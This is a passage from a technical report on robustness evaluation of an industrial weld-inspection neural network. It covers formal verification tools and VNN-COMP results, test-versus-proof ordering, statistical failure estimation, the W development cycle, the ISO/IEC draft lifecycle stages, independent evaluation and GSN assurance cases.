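The property is easy to get wrong. Dimming multiplies every pixel by the same factor, so all the dimmed versions of one photograph lie along a line in the space of possible images. If an engineer instead gives the verifier separate lower and upper limits for each pixel, the resulting set of images is much larger and includes some in which every second pixel is dark. The verifier might return one of these as a counterexample, although no failing lamp could produce it.

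A better way is to add a layer in front of the network that takes the brightness factor as its only input and produces the dimmed photograph. The verifier then has one number to vary instead of thousands. Several benchmarks in the competition use a similar technique. In one, an image generator feeds a digit classifier, and the verifier varies the generator's settings to cover a family of slanted digits. The proof is only as realistic as the generator or dimming layer, a weakness it shares with tests on artificial images.

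If a verification tool doesn't support some of a model's layers, a team may be tempted to simplify the model. ISO/IEC's Part 2 identifies self-attention, the mechanism that transformer networks use to relate parts of the input to each other, as the hardest part of these networks to verify. For the competition's vision transformers, the proposers cut the number of layers and replaced one kind of normalisation with another. They also replaced the main part of an object detector with a much smaller network. These changes are reasonable for a benchmark, but if a factory made them, its proof would apply only to the simplified network, so it would have to deploy that network.

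Whether an authority will accept a formal proof is the least certain input. Khedher and colleagues expect formal evaluation to help companies show compliance with regulations, but they name no authority that has accepted such a proof. Collins Aerospace, which contributed networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components, expects certification authorities to require high-assurance verification. An engineer should still ask whether the assessor will accept a proof before spending weeks on it.

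### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is the best public guide to the current capacity of verification tools because the organisers run every tool themselves on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports 8 teams. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

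Almost a third of the instances came from one set of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those instances. Its results on some other sets are a better guide to what is difficult to verify.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
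| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 100% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
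| VGGNet16, a large image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for VGGNet16, the largest network in the table, but fewer than two-thirds for the smallest image models. This is partly because some of the VGGNet16 properties let only one pixel change, whereas the transformer properties let every pixel change. The proposers of both sets of small photographs had also removed cases that a basic method could prove, so a verifier would probably solve a larger share of unfiltered photographs.

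The perturbations are often tiny by factory standards. The transformer properties allow each pixel to change by 1 level out of 255, but 40% less light lowers a pixel value of 200 by about 41 levels on a typical camera. α,β-CROWN solved 99% of another benchmark, but its camera movements are only around 0.01 millimetres, while the weld competition lets the part shift by 5 millimetres, 500 times as far. A factory therefore can't infer from a solved share of 94% that a verifier could handle its own requirement. A proof for dimming may still be possible, because a single brightness factor is much easier to handle than thousands of independent pixels.

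Training can make a classifier's robustness easier to prove, but it lowers accuracy. The classifier with the 66.0% result came from certified training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the bounds tight. When the permitted change was 8 levels instead of 2, the corresponding model classified only 57.2% of clean photographs correctly, and the verifier proved 35.5% robust. Few factories would accept such low accuracy on clean photographs, even with robustness guarantees.

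Verifiers also contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for 8 of the 13 tools. The winner had one, the fourth-placed NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate had 955, many caused by a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

A verifier can have a clean record in the competition and still be unsound, because when tools disagree, a claimed proof stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. Nobody refuted ACT's results, but the benchmark's proposers had already removed most of the cases with counterexamples and warned that the benchmark might not reveal unsound tools. The organisers hope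 eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that other software can check. Until then, a team can reduce the risk of accepting a false proof by running two independently written verifiers on the same properties.

Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. If the proved margin is very small, rounding on the factory's hardware could change the answer. The team should record the margin with the proof and repeat the verification if it converts the model to a less precise number format.

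### Testing first or proving first

Awadid and colleagues recommended robustness testing first, then formal verification only if the results are satisfactory, because verification takes a lot of resources. At the same 2024 conference, Khedher and colleagues recommended a three-stage pipeline that starts with formal evaluation. If the model is too complex for this or its inputs have too many dimensions, the team attacks the model with inputs designed to make it fail. If the attacks succeed, the team improves the model, for example by adding noisy copies of the training data.

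The two recommendations come from the same programme, Confiance.ai, and Afef Awadid is an author of both. In their section on attacks, Khedher and colleagues advise starting with attacks when proof takes a lot of resources, and they consider it too early to verify a model that is already vulnerable. This advice contradicts the order of their own stages and matches what Awadid and colleagues recommend.

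Saving effort is a strong reason to test an image model before trying to prove it robust. Suppose a test takes effort T, a proof takes effort V, and the model fails the test with probability p, in which case the proof is pointless. Testing first takes T + (1 − p)V on average, while going straight to the proof takes V, so testing first takes less effort if T is less than pV.

If the weld model had the same 6.6% timeout rate as the certified classifier, the timeouts alone would take about 37 hours for 2,000 photographs and one perturbation. A software test might take an hour. Testing first would then save time if more than about 3% of candidate models failed the test, and early versions of a model fail far more often than that.

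SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competition tool, provides some evidence for this. It runs a standard attack, projected gradient descent, and then tries a quick proof by linear bounds. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. On the photographs with 100 classes, it found as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN and proved nothing. Quick methods are thus good at exposing weak models, and computationally intensive methods are mainly useful for models in which the quick ones find no counterexamples.

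However, the tests in Awadid and colleagues' process may not include an attack. After a successful noise test, the team could spend a day of computing to learn that most photographs have a counterexample, which an attack would have revealed in minutes. An attack therefore belongs between the ordinary tests and the proof. Some verifiers already follow this order. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first searches for counterexamples, then tries a rough proof, and uses slower, more precise methods only if needed.

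Attacks can't replace the proof. One benchmark contains counterexamples that its proposers deliberately hid from standard attacks. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. This result shows only that such well-hidden failures can exist, since nobody knows how often ordinary training produces them.

The pipeline's final stage could make this problem worse. The defences that Khedher and colleagues list include gradient masking, which hides the gradients that many attacks use to choose which pixels to change. These attacks then fail more often, even if just as many harmful changes exist. A team that masked the gradients and repeated the same attack could therefore report an improvement in robustness that hadn't happened. To find out, it would need a proof or an attack that uses only the model's outputs. Such attacks can be slow. One that estimates the gradient from the model's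 probability scores needs two queries per input value, or 20,000 for each step on a photograph of 10,000 pixels.

Proving before testing is better when the network is small and its inputs have a physical meaning. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs that describe the position and motion of two aircraft, so engineers can state a property for a whole region of the sky instead of for one recorded encounter. Testing 100 values of each input would take 10 billion runs and still leave gaps between the values. PyRAT, a verifier from CEA-List, proved dozens of these properties in under three seconds each, so testing first would save almost no time.

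The team also has reason to check early whether verification is feasible, whichever order it prefers for the finished model. If the safety argument will depend on a proof, the team has to choose a supported architecture, and perhaps certified training, before it trains the model. A team that tests a transformer for three months before looking for a verifier may have to start again. It could avoid this by running a verifier on a small prototype in the first week.

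Proofs have an advantage over statistical tests when a team makes repeated attempts. If a team tries ten settings of a sound verifier and only the last one succeeds, the proof is still valid, while ten attempts at a statistical test give a bad model ten chances to pass by luck. This advantage shrinks when verifiers have bugs, because a team that tries tools until one reports success may have chosen a tool that reports it wrongly.

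The advantage also applies only within each photograph. If a verifier proves that 1,900 of 2,000 sampled welds keep their correct label throughout the range of light, 95% is still only an estimate of the proportion of future welds that would do so, with a lower bound of about 94.2% at 95% confidence.

### Estimating the probability of a violation

Many image models will be too large to verify, and a few thousand ordinary tests can't rule out rare failures. As a compromise, engineers can estimate the probability that a random perturbation of a given photograph violates the property. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 includes this approach, called statistical reliability engineering.

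The direct method is to draw n random perturbations and count the violations. If there are none, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a violation is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. To show that this probability is below one in a million, an engineer needs about 3 million perturbed copies with no violation. At 1,000 images a second, this takes 50 minutes for one photograph and 69 days for 2,000, which is longer than many proofs take.

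Reliability engineers avoid this problem by estimating the probability of a rare failure in stages. For the weld model, they could use the margin by which the score for KO exceeds the next-highest score. They draw 1,000 random noise patterns and keep the 100 with the smallest margins. They then make small random changes to those 100 to produce 1,000 new patterns, none with a margin larger than the largest among the 100, and repeat the selection. If a tenth of the patterns in the sixth stage have a margin of 0 or less, the estimated probability of a violation is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This takes about 6,000 images per photograph instead of 3 million, although the engineers may have to discard some patterns.

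The method depends on small margins leading towards the violations. If the violations lie in a pocket surrounded by large margins, every stage can move away from them, and the estimate will be far too low.

Even a perfect estimate is not a proof. Suppose the weld model fails only when the brightness factor is between 0.7300000 and 0.7300001. If the engineer draws factors uniformly at random from 0.6 to 1, the probability of a violation is one in 4 million, and a million draws have a 78% chance of missing it. A verifier would have to report the failure or return "unknown". If a worn lamp settled in that range, the model would fail on every photograph of the weld until someone replaced the lamp.

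Some verification tools now offer probabilistic results, so a reader has to check which kind of result a report contains. NNV has a mode for large networks based on conformal prediction, which uses sampled runs to set limits that will contain the output for a new random sample with a stated probability. SobolBox, another competitor, estimates a network's range of outputs from samples and reports that the property holds if that range contains no violation. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers penalised 2 of SobolBox's answers on a set of 21 properties of image generators.

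A probability can still be the more relevant result. Noise from a warm sensor is random, and a verifier that checks every possible noise pattern may reject a model because of one that the sensor is extremely unlikely to produce. For such noise, a well-supported estimate of one in a million may be enough for the factory. The same estimate would be of little use against deliberate tampering. The requirement should therefore specify the distribution of the perturbations as well as the critical probability, and the engineers should justify that distribution with measurements from the real sensor.

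## Where the evaluation sits in development and who performs it

Engineers can evaluate the weld model as soon as they have trained it, long before the rest of the inspection station exists. The station also needs a camera, lamps, a computer beside the production line and a screen for the operator. Systems engineers plan such work with the V cycle, a widely used diagram of system development from requirements to final tests.

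### From the V cycle to the W cycle

Wu (2024) explains in *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* that the left leg of the V represents decomposition and the right leg integration. Going down the left leg, engineers divide the system into subsystems and components and write requirements for each. Going up the right leg, they assemble the parts and check each level against its requirements. For the weld line, they would test the camera alone, then the complete station, then the station in the running factory.

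A conventional software component fits at the bottom of the V, where engineers write the code and start testing it. A trained model fits less well there because training may produce a poor model, and engineers may also spoil a good one when they convert it into software for the factory's computer. The W cycle therefore has one V for training and another for implementation. *CoDANN II* (2021), which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote with the company Daedalean, traces the W cycle to their joint report of 2020.

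Awadid and Robert base their W cycle on the standard ISO/IEC 5338 and place the evaluation at the end of the training V, before software implementation. If the weld model fails in dim light on the developers' machines, the engineers find out before they spend weeks converting it. If it passes there but fails the same test on the factory's computer, they know to examine the conversion.

The evaluation also covers what Awadid and Robert call "complementary software items", such as a program that crops each photograph and evens out its brightness. Engineers should dim the photograph before this program runs, because a failing lamp would darken the photograph before any software processed it. If they dim the program's output instead, they may fail the model for a problem that the program would have corrected.

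ISO/IEC 5338 (ISO/IEC, 2023) keeps some processes from the older system and software standards, modifies others and adds new ones for AI. It lists continuous validation separately from verification and validation, partly because a model can become outdated if the incoming data changes or people come to want a different output for the same data. A team therefore still has to validate the model after finishing the W-shaped process.

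*Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) argues that statistical models can't provide the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. It cites the safety researcher Koopman for the view that ML breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. The W cycle doesn't remove this problem, since the evaluation still produces an estimate. But engineers also work with failure rates for lamps and sensors, and they can design a system around an imperfect part if they know how often it fails.

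### From a hazard to a tolerance, and back

The tolerance for the model should come from a hazard in the system. In an invented example, the safety engineer identifies the hazard of a car leaving with a weak weld, and decides that at most 10 defective welds in every 100,000 may leave the factory. The system engineer knows that about 1,000 in every 100,000 welds are defective when they reach the station. The operator inspects every weld that the model labels KO or UNKNOWN and is assumed, for simplicity, to find every defect among them.

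A defective weld can then leave only if the model labels it OK. The model may mislabel at most 10 of the 1,000 defective welds, a miss rate of 1%. If it misses 0.5% in normal light, the tolerance in dim light is an increase of 0.5 percentage points.

Now suppose the factory adds an ultrasonic check after the station, and this check catches 95% of the defects the model misses. The model may then miss 200 of the 1,000, because the check will catch 190 of them. The table shows what happens if dim light lowers the model's accuracy on defective welds by 3 points, which raises the miss rate to 3.5%.

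| | Model alone | Model and ultrasonic check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest acceptable miss rate | 1% | 20% |
| Tolerance in dim light | 0.5 points | 19.5 points |
| Defective welds that leave, per 100,000, after a 3-point drop | 35 | About 2 |
| Fewest defective test welds needed, if the model misses none | 299 | 14 |

The same drop is dangerous in one design and harmless in the other. The ultrasonic check also makes the model's requirement much easier to prove, as the bottom row shows for 95% confidence. The National Academies describe choosing an accuracy target as a trade-off among the cost of collecting data, the resulting error rate, and the cost and complexity of handling errors elsewhere in the design.

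The system engineer can't assume that the 95% figure applies. If thin seams are difficult for both the model and the ultrasonic check, the check might find only half of the defects the model misses. After the 3-point drop, about 17 defective welds per 100,000 would then go undetected, which is above the limit. The robustness report should therefore list the welds the model missed, so that someone can put them through the ultrasonic check.

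The kind of error matters too. If accuracy falls by 3 percentage points only because the model labels more sound welds UNKNOWN, the operator must inspect 3,000 more welds per 100,000, but no more defective welds get through undetected.

The result then goes back up the right leg. Suppose the ML algorithm engineer tests the model on 400 defective welds in dim light, and it misses 3. The measured miss rate is 0.75%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 1.9%. From that bound, the system engineer calculates that up to 19 defective welds per 100,000 could get through undetected if the model works alone, and about 1 with the ultrasonic check. The model has therefore met the requirement for working with the check, but not the one for working alone. The safety engineer can use that conclusion in the assurance case, together with the evidence on the check.

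### The stages in the draft standard

ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 extends robustness assessment to the whole life of a model. According to a catalogue entry, the draft had reached stage 40.60, the close of a vote, by 28 April 2026, so the final wording may differ.

| Stage | What the organisation does | Main wording | Example for the weld model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception | Specifies the robustness objectives, metrics and perturbations, and normally the thresholds | Shall | Set the tolerance for each light level |
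| Design and development | Describes the data and prepares the assessment | Shall | Record the expected light levels, seam types and image noise |
| Verification and validation | Measures each part of the domain against its threshold | Shall | Run the dimming test |
| Deployment | Assesses the effect of new arithmetic or a new technology stack | Should | Repeat the test on the factory's computer |
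| Operation and monitoring | Regularly collects representative data and applies the same thresholds | Shall | Test on recent photographs from the line |
| Continuous validation, if the model keeps learning | Assesses the updated model on both the new and the previous data distribution | Shall | Check that learning a new seam type has not harmed results on old ones |
| Re-evaluation | Repeats the original verification and validation and the later assessments, and documents changes in the model and its domain | Shall | Carry out a full review halfway through the station's life |
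| Retirement | Makes a final assessment | Should | Leave a record for the designers of the next model |

The draft only recommends the assessment at deployment, which is too weak for a safety-critical system because an organisation could apparently follow the draft without testing the converted model. If an organisation does make the assessment, the draft requires it to consider the change of arithmetic in each operation and any reordering of calculations, where applicable.

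The draft links the frequency of assessment during operation to the risk, but the weld factory would also have trouble getting the data. The operator no longer inspects welds that the model labels OK, so nobody knows which of those are defective. Inspecting a random sample wouldn't help much, because even at a miss rate of 3.5%, only about 35 of the roughly 99,000 welds labelled OK would be defective. A random sample of 1,000 would have about a 30% chance of including at least one of them.

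The factory can get better evidence by regularly sending known defective welds through the station. It can also monitor the conditions that the earlier test relied on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the purpose of monitoring as ensuring that design-time assumptions remain valid during operation. A light sensor can check one such assumption for the weld model thousands of times a day without anyone inspecting a weld.

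### After the move to the factory's computer

Developers usually train a model on powerful machines, but the station may have a small computer that stores numbers less precisely. *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, a white paper from the defence and aerospace company Thales, recommends running the test datasets from the training V again on the target hardware. Engineers also test memory, power consumption, running time and delay. The operator needs the model's answer before the weld leaves the station.

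In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) look for an alternative to repeating every check. One option is to reproduce the training software's calculations exactly, but this takes a great deal of work and applies to only one version of that software. Exact reproduction is difficult because rounding can change the result when a computer adds the same numbers in a different order.

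They propose reserving part of the permitted error for the conversion. Let R be the permitted error, g the part reserved, and ε the largest difference allowed between the outputs of the original and converted models on the test data. The engineers choose ε and g so that, if the original model's error is at most R − g, the converted model's error is at most R. For example, suppose a model locates weld seams and its error must never exceed 0.5 millimetres. If the largest error before conversion is 0.4 millimetres, conversion may shift any answer by up to 0.1 millimetres.

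The same idea works for classification. At 20% dimming, the weld model's accuracy fell by 1.5 points, with an upper bound of 2.1. Suppose conversion changes each of the model's scores for OK, KO and UNKNOWN by at most 0.01. A label can then change only if the two highest scores were within 0.02 of each other. If this is true of 4 clean photographs and 10 dimmed ones, all of different welds, the drop could rise by at most 0.7 points, to 2.2. The upper bound would be about 2.9, still below the tolerance of 3.

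Valot and colleagues found in industrial cases that converted models can keep the required properties even when they use less precise numbers or run on an embedded computer. For the weld model, however, repeating the test would be simpler. The engineers have to run the converted model on the photographs anyway to measure the differences in its scores, and they already have the labels to count its errors. The calculation helps more when there are many metrics to check. It could also extend a formal proof to the converted model, but only if the engineers have a limit on the difference in scores for every input the proof covers. Measurements on test photographs don't provide that limit, because they don't cover the inputs between the photographs.

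### Changes that should trigger a new test

An engineer who knows which facts an old result depends on can decide how much of the work to repeat.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer apply | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New weights, for example after retraining | Any of the model's answers may have changed | Repeat every test, on photographs that the developers have not used |
| Reduced numerical precision | Rounding can reverse close decisions | Test the converted model on the same photographs and recheck any proofs |
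| New sensor | The new camera may differ in noise, colour and response to light | Recalibrate the brightness scale, take new photographs and repeat every test |
| New site | The lamps, steel and mix of seams may differ | Compare the site with the domain of use, then test on local photographs |
| New system design | The model is the same but its tolerance may differ | Compare the existing results with the new tolerance, and test further only if they don't cover it |

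Teams can easily overlook a new site because the model has not changed. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system whose developers used a university hospital's data for training. Another hospital then adopts it, but treats mainly military veterans or rural patients, who may differ a great deal from those in the training data. A second car factory could cause the same problem if it uses more of a seam type that was rare in the first.

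A system change can also make a model that passed its evaluation unsafe. If the factory removes the ultrasonic check to save time, the acceptable miss rate falls from 20% to 1%. The engineers can tell without rerunning the model that an upper bound of 1.9% on its miss rate is now too high.

Thales argues that completing the whole W cycle for every rapid update would take too much time and money to be feasible. Its example is a system that recognises military vehicles, which an enemy can camouflage overnight with vegetation. Thales wants companies to work with the approving authorities to develop new methods for formally weighing the safety risk of a quick update against the needs of the mission.

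The supply of unseen defective welds, rather than computing time, limits how often the weld model can go through a final test, since software can run thousands of photographs in an hour or so. If the developers retrained the model every week and used 299 new defective welds in each final test, the factory would need about 15,500 a year. The Renault dataset has about 1,600 in total. With quarterly updates, the factory would need about 1,200 a year. It could still try out weekly versions in the meantime, provided that the operator inspects every weld and the newer version only runs alongside the current one.

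### Life cycles that continue after deployment

Developers of automated vehicles face constant change on a larger scale. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) compares three of these developers' approaches.

The VVM project keeps the V-model but organises it around scenarios, which break the open world into a manageable set of tests. A robustness requirement would then apply to a particular situation, such as a pedestrian crossing in heavy rain, and engineers would consider the test result when assessing the remaining risk. For the weld line, the equivalent would be a failing-lamp scenario that combines dimming and blur.

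Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, treats measurements from before deployment as predictions and compares them with later performance on the road. The weld factory could make the same comparison after a real lamp failure, if the operator inspects all the welds from that period. If the predicted miss rate was 1% and the inspections show 4%, the engineers should correct the dimming software or the test data as well as the model.

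Tesla uses a loop it calls the data engine. Engineers train a model and run it in customers' cars in shadow mode, where it makes predictions without controlling the car. More than 200 triggers detect suspicious predictions. The engineers add data from those cases, update the tests, retrain the model and run it in shadow mode again. This is a good way to find perturbations that nobody had listed, such as oil on a lens. However, Ullrich and colleagues note that Tesla has not explained the safety argument for moving a model from shadow mode to actual operation.

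Ullrich and colleagues combine these ideas in an "iterative data-based V-model", but they let each organisation choose its own safety argument. The W cycle better defines what a model has to pass before release, but the data engine is better at finding conditions that the requirement missed. Thales handles unexpected conditions with runtime assurance, in which the system checks its own behaviour during use and switches to a backup or reduces its functions if something goes wrong. For the weld line, a simple version would label every photograph UNKNOWN when the light falls below the tested range.

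### Who does what

Wu interviewed 11 people from 9 software companies and found that they struggled with not knowing who was responsible for testing the whole system, a problem earlier research had also reported. He concludes that the V-model's clear boundaries between system, subsystem and component would help, although following the model takes more effort. All 11 were developers or ML scientists, some also with management experience, so the study doesn't include a safety engineer's view.

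In the Confiance.ai model, the ML algorithm engineer performs the robustness test. The table extends that assignment with a suggested division of the remaining work for the weld line.

| Task | Who performs it | Who supplies the inputs | Who receives the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set the limit on defective welds that may leave | Safety engineer | System engineer | System engineer |
| Define the domain of use and the tolerances | System engineer | Safety engineer | Data engineer, ML algorithm engineer |
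| Collect and label the test photographs | Data engineer | System engineer | ML algorithm engineer |
| Run the robustness test | ML algorithm engineer | System engineer, data engineer | System engineer, safety engineer |
| Choose what to do after a failure | System engineer | ML algorithm engineer | Safety engineer |
| Convert the model | Software engineer | ML algorithm engineer | ML algorithm engineer, for the repeat test |
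| Monitor the line and report changes | Production engineer | System engineer | System engineer |
| Use the results in the assurance case | Safety engineer | System engineer, ML algorithm engineer | Assessor |

The system engineer chooses what to do after a failure because the options affect more than the model. For example, an ML algorithm engineer can propose a narrower domain of use, but narrowing the domain would give the operator more welds to inspect and might require a new light sensor. The production engineer needs the list of triggers in writing because the person who orders a replacement camera may not know that the old test depended on the previous camera.

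### The developer or an independent evaluator

The Confiance.ai process model assigns testing to the same role that trains the machine learning model, but other publications recommend more separation between developer and evaluator. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021) was written for the US Department of Defense, where the developer is often a contractor and the evaluator a government team or an outside body. The evaluator tests the model on data that the developer has never seen. The developer may provide its own assessment, but this should not replace the evaluator's.

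Their main argument is that a developer wants a model that works in the field but also has a very strong motive to meet the evaluation criteria. If the main criterion is accuracy on a known test set, a model that has memorised the set may score higher than one that handles real variation better. EASA's W cycle likewise includes a step called "Independent data and learning verification", and the National Academies want a separate team with its own data.

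The argument for having developers perform the evaluation is that a robustness test is easy to get wrong. Awadid and Robert observe that existing methods require substantial knowledge of ML algorithm engineering. An outsider might supply pixel values from 0 to 255 to a model that expects values from 0 to 1, and mistake the resulting failure for poor robustness. Developers may also know where to look for weaknesses. If nearly all the dim photographs in the training data show one type of seam, they will want to test dim photographs of the other types, while an outsider with a general test set could miss the problem.

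How much the evaluator must know about the model depends on the method. A dimming test requires only the model's answers and clear instructions for preparing the photographs. Many adversarial attacks and most formal proofs also require access to the model's internal structure, which a supplier may not want to share. Some results of these methods are still easy to check. For example, if a developer's attack produces a harmful image, anyone can confirm it by running the model once.

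The developers' knowledge makes them useful in designing the test, but it does not justify letting them decide alone whether their model has passed. They can give the evaluator the model, written instructions, a list of suspected weaknesses and a few sample photographs with the expected scores. The evaluator first runs the model on the samples to detect mistakes in the setup, then runs the final test on photographs the developers have not seen.

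The Confiance.ai process allows this arrangement because it assigns the test to a role, which more than one person can fill. The factory only has to add a rule that nobody may run the final test on a model they helped to train. If the factory employs only one ML algorithm engineer, that person can prepare the test software, and the data engineer can run it on the unseen photographs and send the results directly to the safety engineer.

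## From the evaluation result to the assurance case

Suppose the weld model missed 3 of 400 defective welds in dim light during a robustness evaluation. A safety assessor can't tell from this figure alone whether the inspection station is safe enough. The assessor also needs to know which claim the figure supports, what else must be true for that claim to hold, and where to find the evidence for it. Engineers set this out in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated context. When the property is safety, they usually call it a safety case.

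### A small argument for the weld model

About 1,000 of every 100,000 welds are defective, and at most 10 of those may leave the factory. Suppose the safety engineer cautiously assumes that the ultrasonic check finds only half of the defects the model misses. The model may then miss at most 20 of the 1,000, or 2%. The test gives an upper bound of 1.9% on the model's miss rate at 95% confidence, so the model passes.

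To turn this result into evidence, the engineers must first write down the claim it supports. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) cites the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition of a claim as a true-or-false statement that limits both the value of a property and the uncertainty about that value. "The model misses at most 2% of defective welds at 80 lumens, with 95% confidence" meets this definition, but "The model copes with dim light" does not, because it limits neither the value nor the uncertainty.

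Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how a goal divides into smaller ones, and a solution is evidence that directly supports a goal. Engineers can also attach context, assumptions and justifications. The table gives a small GSN argument in words. A full version would have more goals like G2, for blur, rotation and so on.

| Element | Content | Attached to |
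| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal G1 | The trained model is robust in its domain of use | (top claim) |
| Context C1 | The domain of use includes light from 80 to 140 lumens | G1 |
| Context C2 | "Robust" means missing at most 2% of defective welds under every listed perturbation, with 95% confidence | G1 |
| Strategy S1 | Argue over each listed perturbation separately | G1 |
| Assumption A1 | The list includes every perturbation that matters on the line | S1 |
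| Goal G2 | The model misses at most 2% of defective welds when a lamp failure reduces the light to 80 lumens | S1 |
| Goal G3 | It misses at most 2% in photographs that software has darkened to that level | G2 |
| Goal G4 | The darkened photographs resemble those the camera takes when a lamp fails | G2 |
| Goal G5 | The test welds are typical of defects on the line, and the developers had not used them | G2 |
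| Solution Sn1 | Robustness report, with 3 misses in 400 and an upper bound of 1.9% | G3 |
| Solution Sn2 | The data engineer's records of where the test welds came from | G5 |

The test report supports G3 but provides no evidence for G4. Testing 4,000 defective welds instead of 400 would tighten the bound in G3, but it would not show how a failing lamp changes a photograph. GSN has a symbol for an undeveloped goal, so the engineers can show this gap in the assurance case.

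Assumption A1 has no evidence either. GSN lets engineers treat an assumption as true within the argument, but an assessor should still ask who compiled the list of perturbations and how. Strategy S1 takes the perturbations one at a time, so the argument doesn't cover a failing lamp that causes both dimming and blur unless the engineers add a goal for that combination.

### The Confiance.ai loop

*Assurance Cases to face the complexity of ML-based systems verification* (Mussot, Jenn et al., 2024) describes how Confiance.ai connects such arguments to its process models. The six-step approach combines a model of the engineering workflow, a list of the properties the system should have, and an argument that the system has them.

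1. Pick an exchange item from the process model, such as the trained weld model.
2. Pick a property that the item should have, such as robustness.
3. Take a generic argument for that property. This is a GSN template with blanks to fill in and several branches to choose from.
4. Adapt the argument to the project. For example, the engineers fill in the limit of 2%, and drop the branch on formal proof if the network is too large to verify.
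5. Identify the evidence that each remaining goal needs. G3 needs the test report, and G4 needs photographs of the same welds under normal and dimmed lamps.
6. Update the workflow with the activities that produce this evidence. The engineers add "photograph 200 welds under dimmed lamps", assign it to the data engineer, and link its output to the robustness report.

The original process had no activity for taking these photographs, and the engineers discovered the need for one by writing the argument. They can also work in the opposite direction, from the process to the argument. *Justifying trust in AI/ML system using Engineering Models and Assurance Cases* (Adeljouma, Chenevier and colleagues, 2022), an earlier presentation from the programme, suggests asking what the failure modes of each activity are. For instance, an engineer darkening the photographs may use the wrong factor because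 the camera doesn't store brightness in proportion to the light. The argument then needs another goal, that the factor corresponds to a real drop to 80 lumens, and the process needs a calibration record to support it.

Each new exchange item can start another round. The paired photographs are useful only if nobody moved the weld between the two shots, so engineers also have to argue that nobody did. According to Obeo, engineers stop dividing a claim when it is easy to prove or there is a consensus that it is true. The assessor should be part of that consensus, since the developers may agree too easily that their own photographs are realistic.

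Obeo's extension to Capella supports the loop by letting engineers attach properties to exchange items and combine them into conditions on an activity. These conditions form a kind of contract. A contract for "run the test" could require reliable labels and unseen photographs as inputs and, as output, a report that gives the exact model version. Mussot and colleagues also present tools that automatically produce verification and validation plans for particular properties. This could save a lot of work, but the plan can only be as complete as the argument behind it. For example, if the template has no goal like G4, the plan will not include the photographs.

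### The six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York made the same connection starting from the assurance argument. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and Hawkins, 2020) presents reusable argument patterns and adds a process, because a pattern alone does not specify what evidence a project must generate or which activities generate it.

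The current version of that work is AMLAS, the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages. Engineers finish each stage by filling in a GSN pattern, and the completed patterns together form the safety case for the ML component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the stages with a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car.

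| Stage | What the engineers do | Stop-sign example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scoping | Decide which system safety requirements the component must meet, without yet choosing an ML metric | Detect any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into ML requirements for performance and robustness, and validate them | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of weather, light and damage to the sign |
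| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Remove signs not used on UK roads, and add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | Build candidate models, record the decisions and choose a model | Choose the best trade-off between missed and false signs |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model independently, prove properties of it, or both | Find the level of fog at which it no longer meets the requirement |
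| 6. Deployment | Check the hardware and the assumptions, test the integrated component and plan its monitoring | Repeat the verification after compressing the model for the car's computer |

Mean average precision is a score that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how accurately it locates the signs. Paterson and colleagues want engineers to justify using it by showing that a detector with a score of 0.90 also meets the original requirements on missed signs, false signs and position. This check is sensible because two detectors with the same score could miss different numbers of signs.

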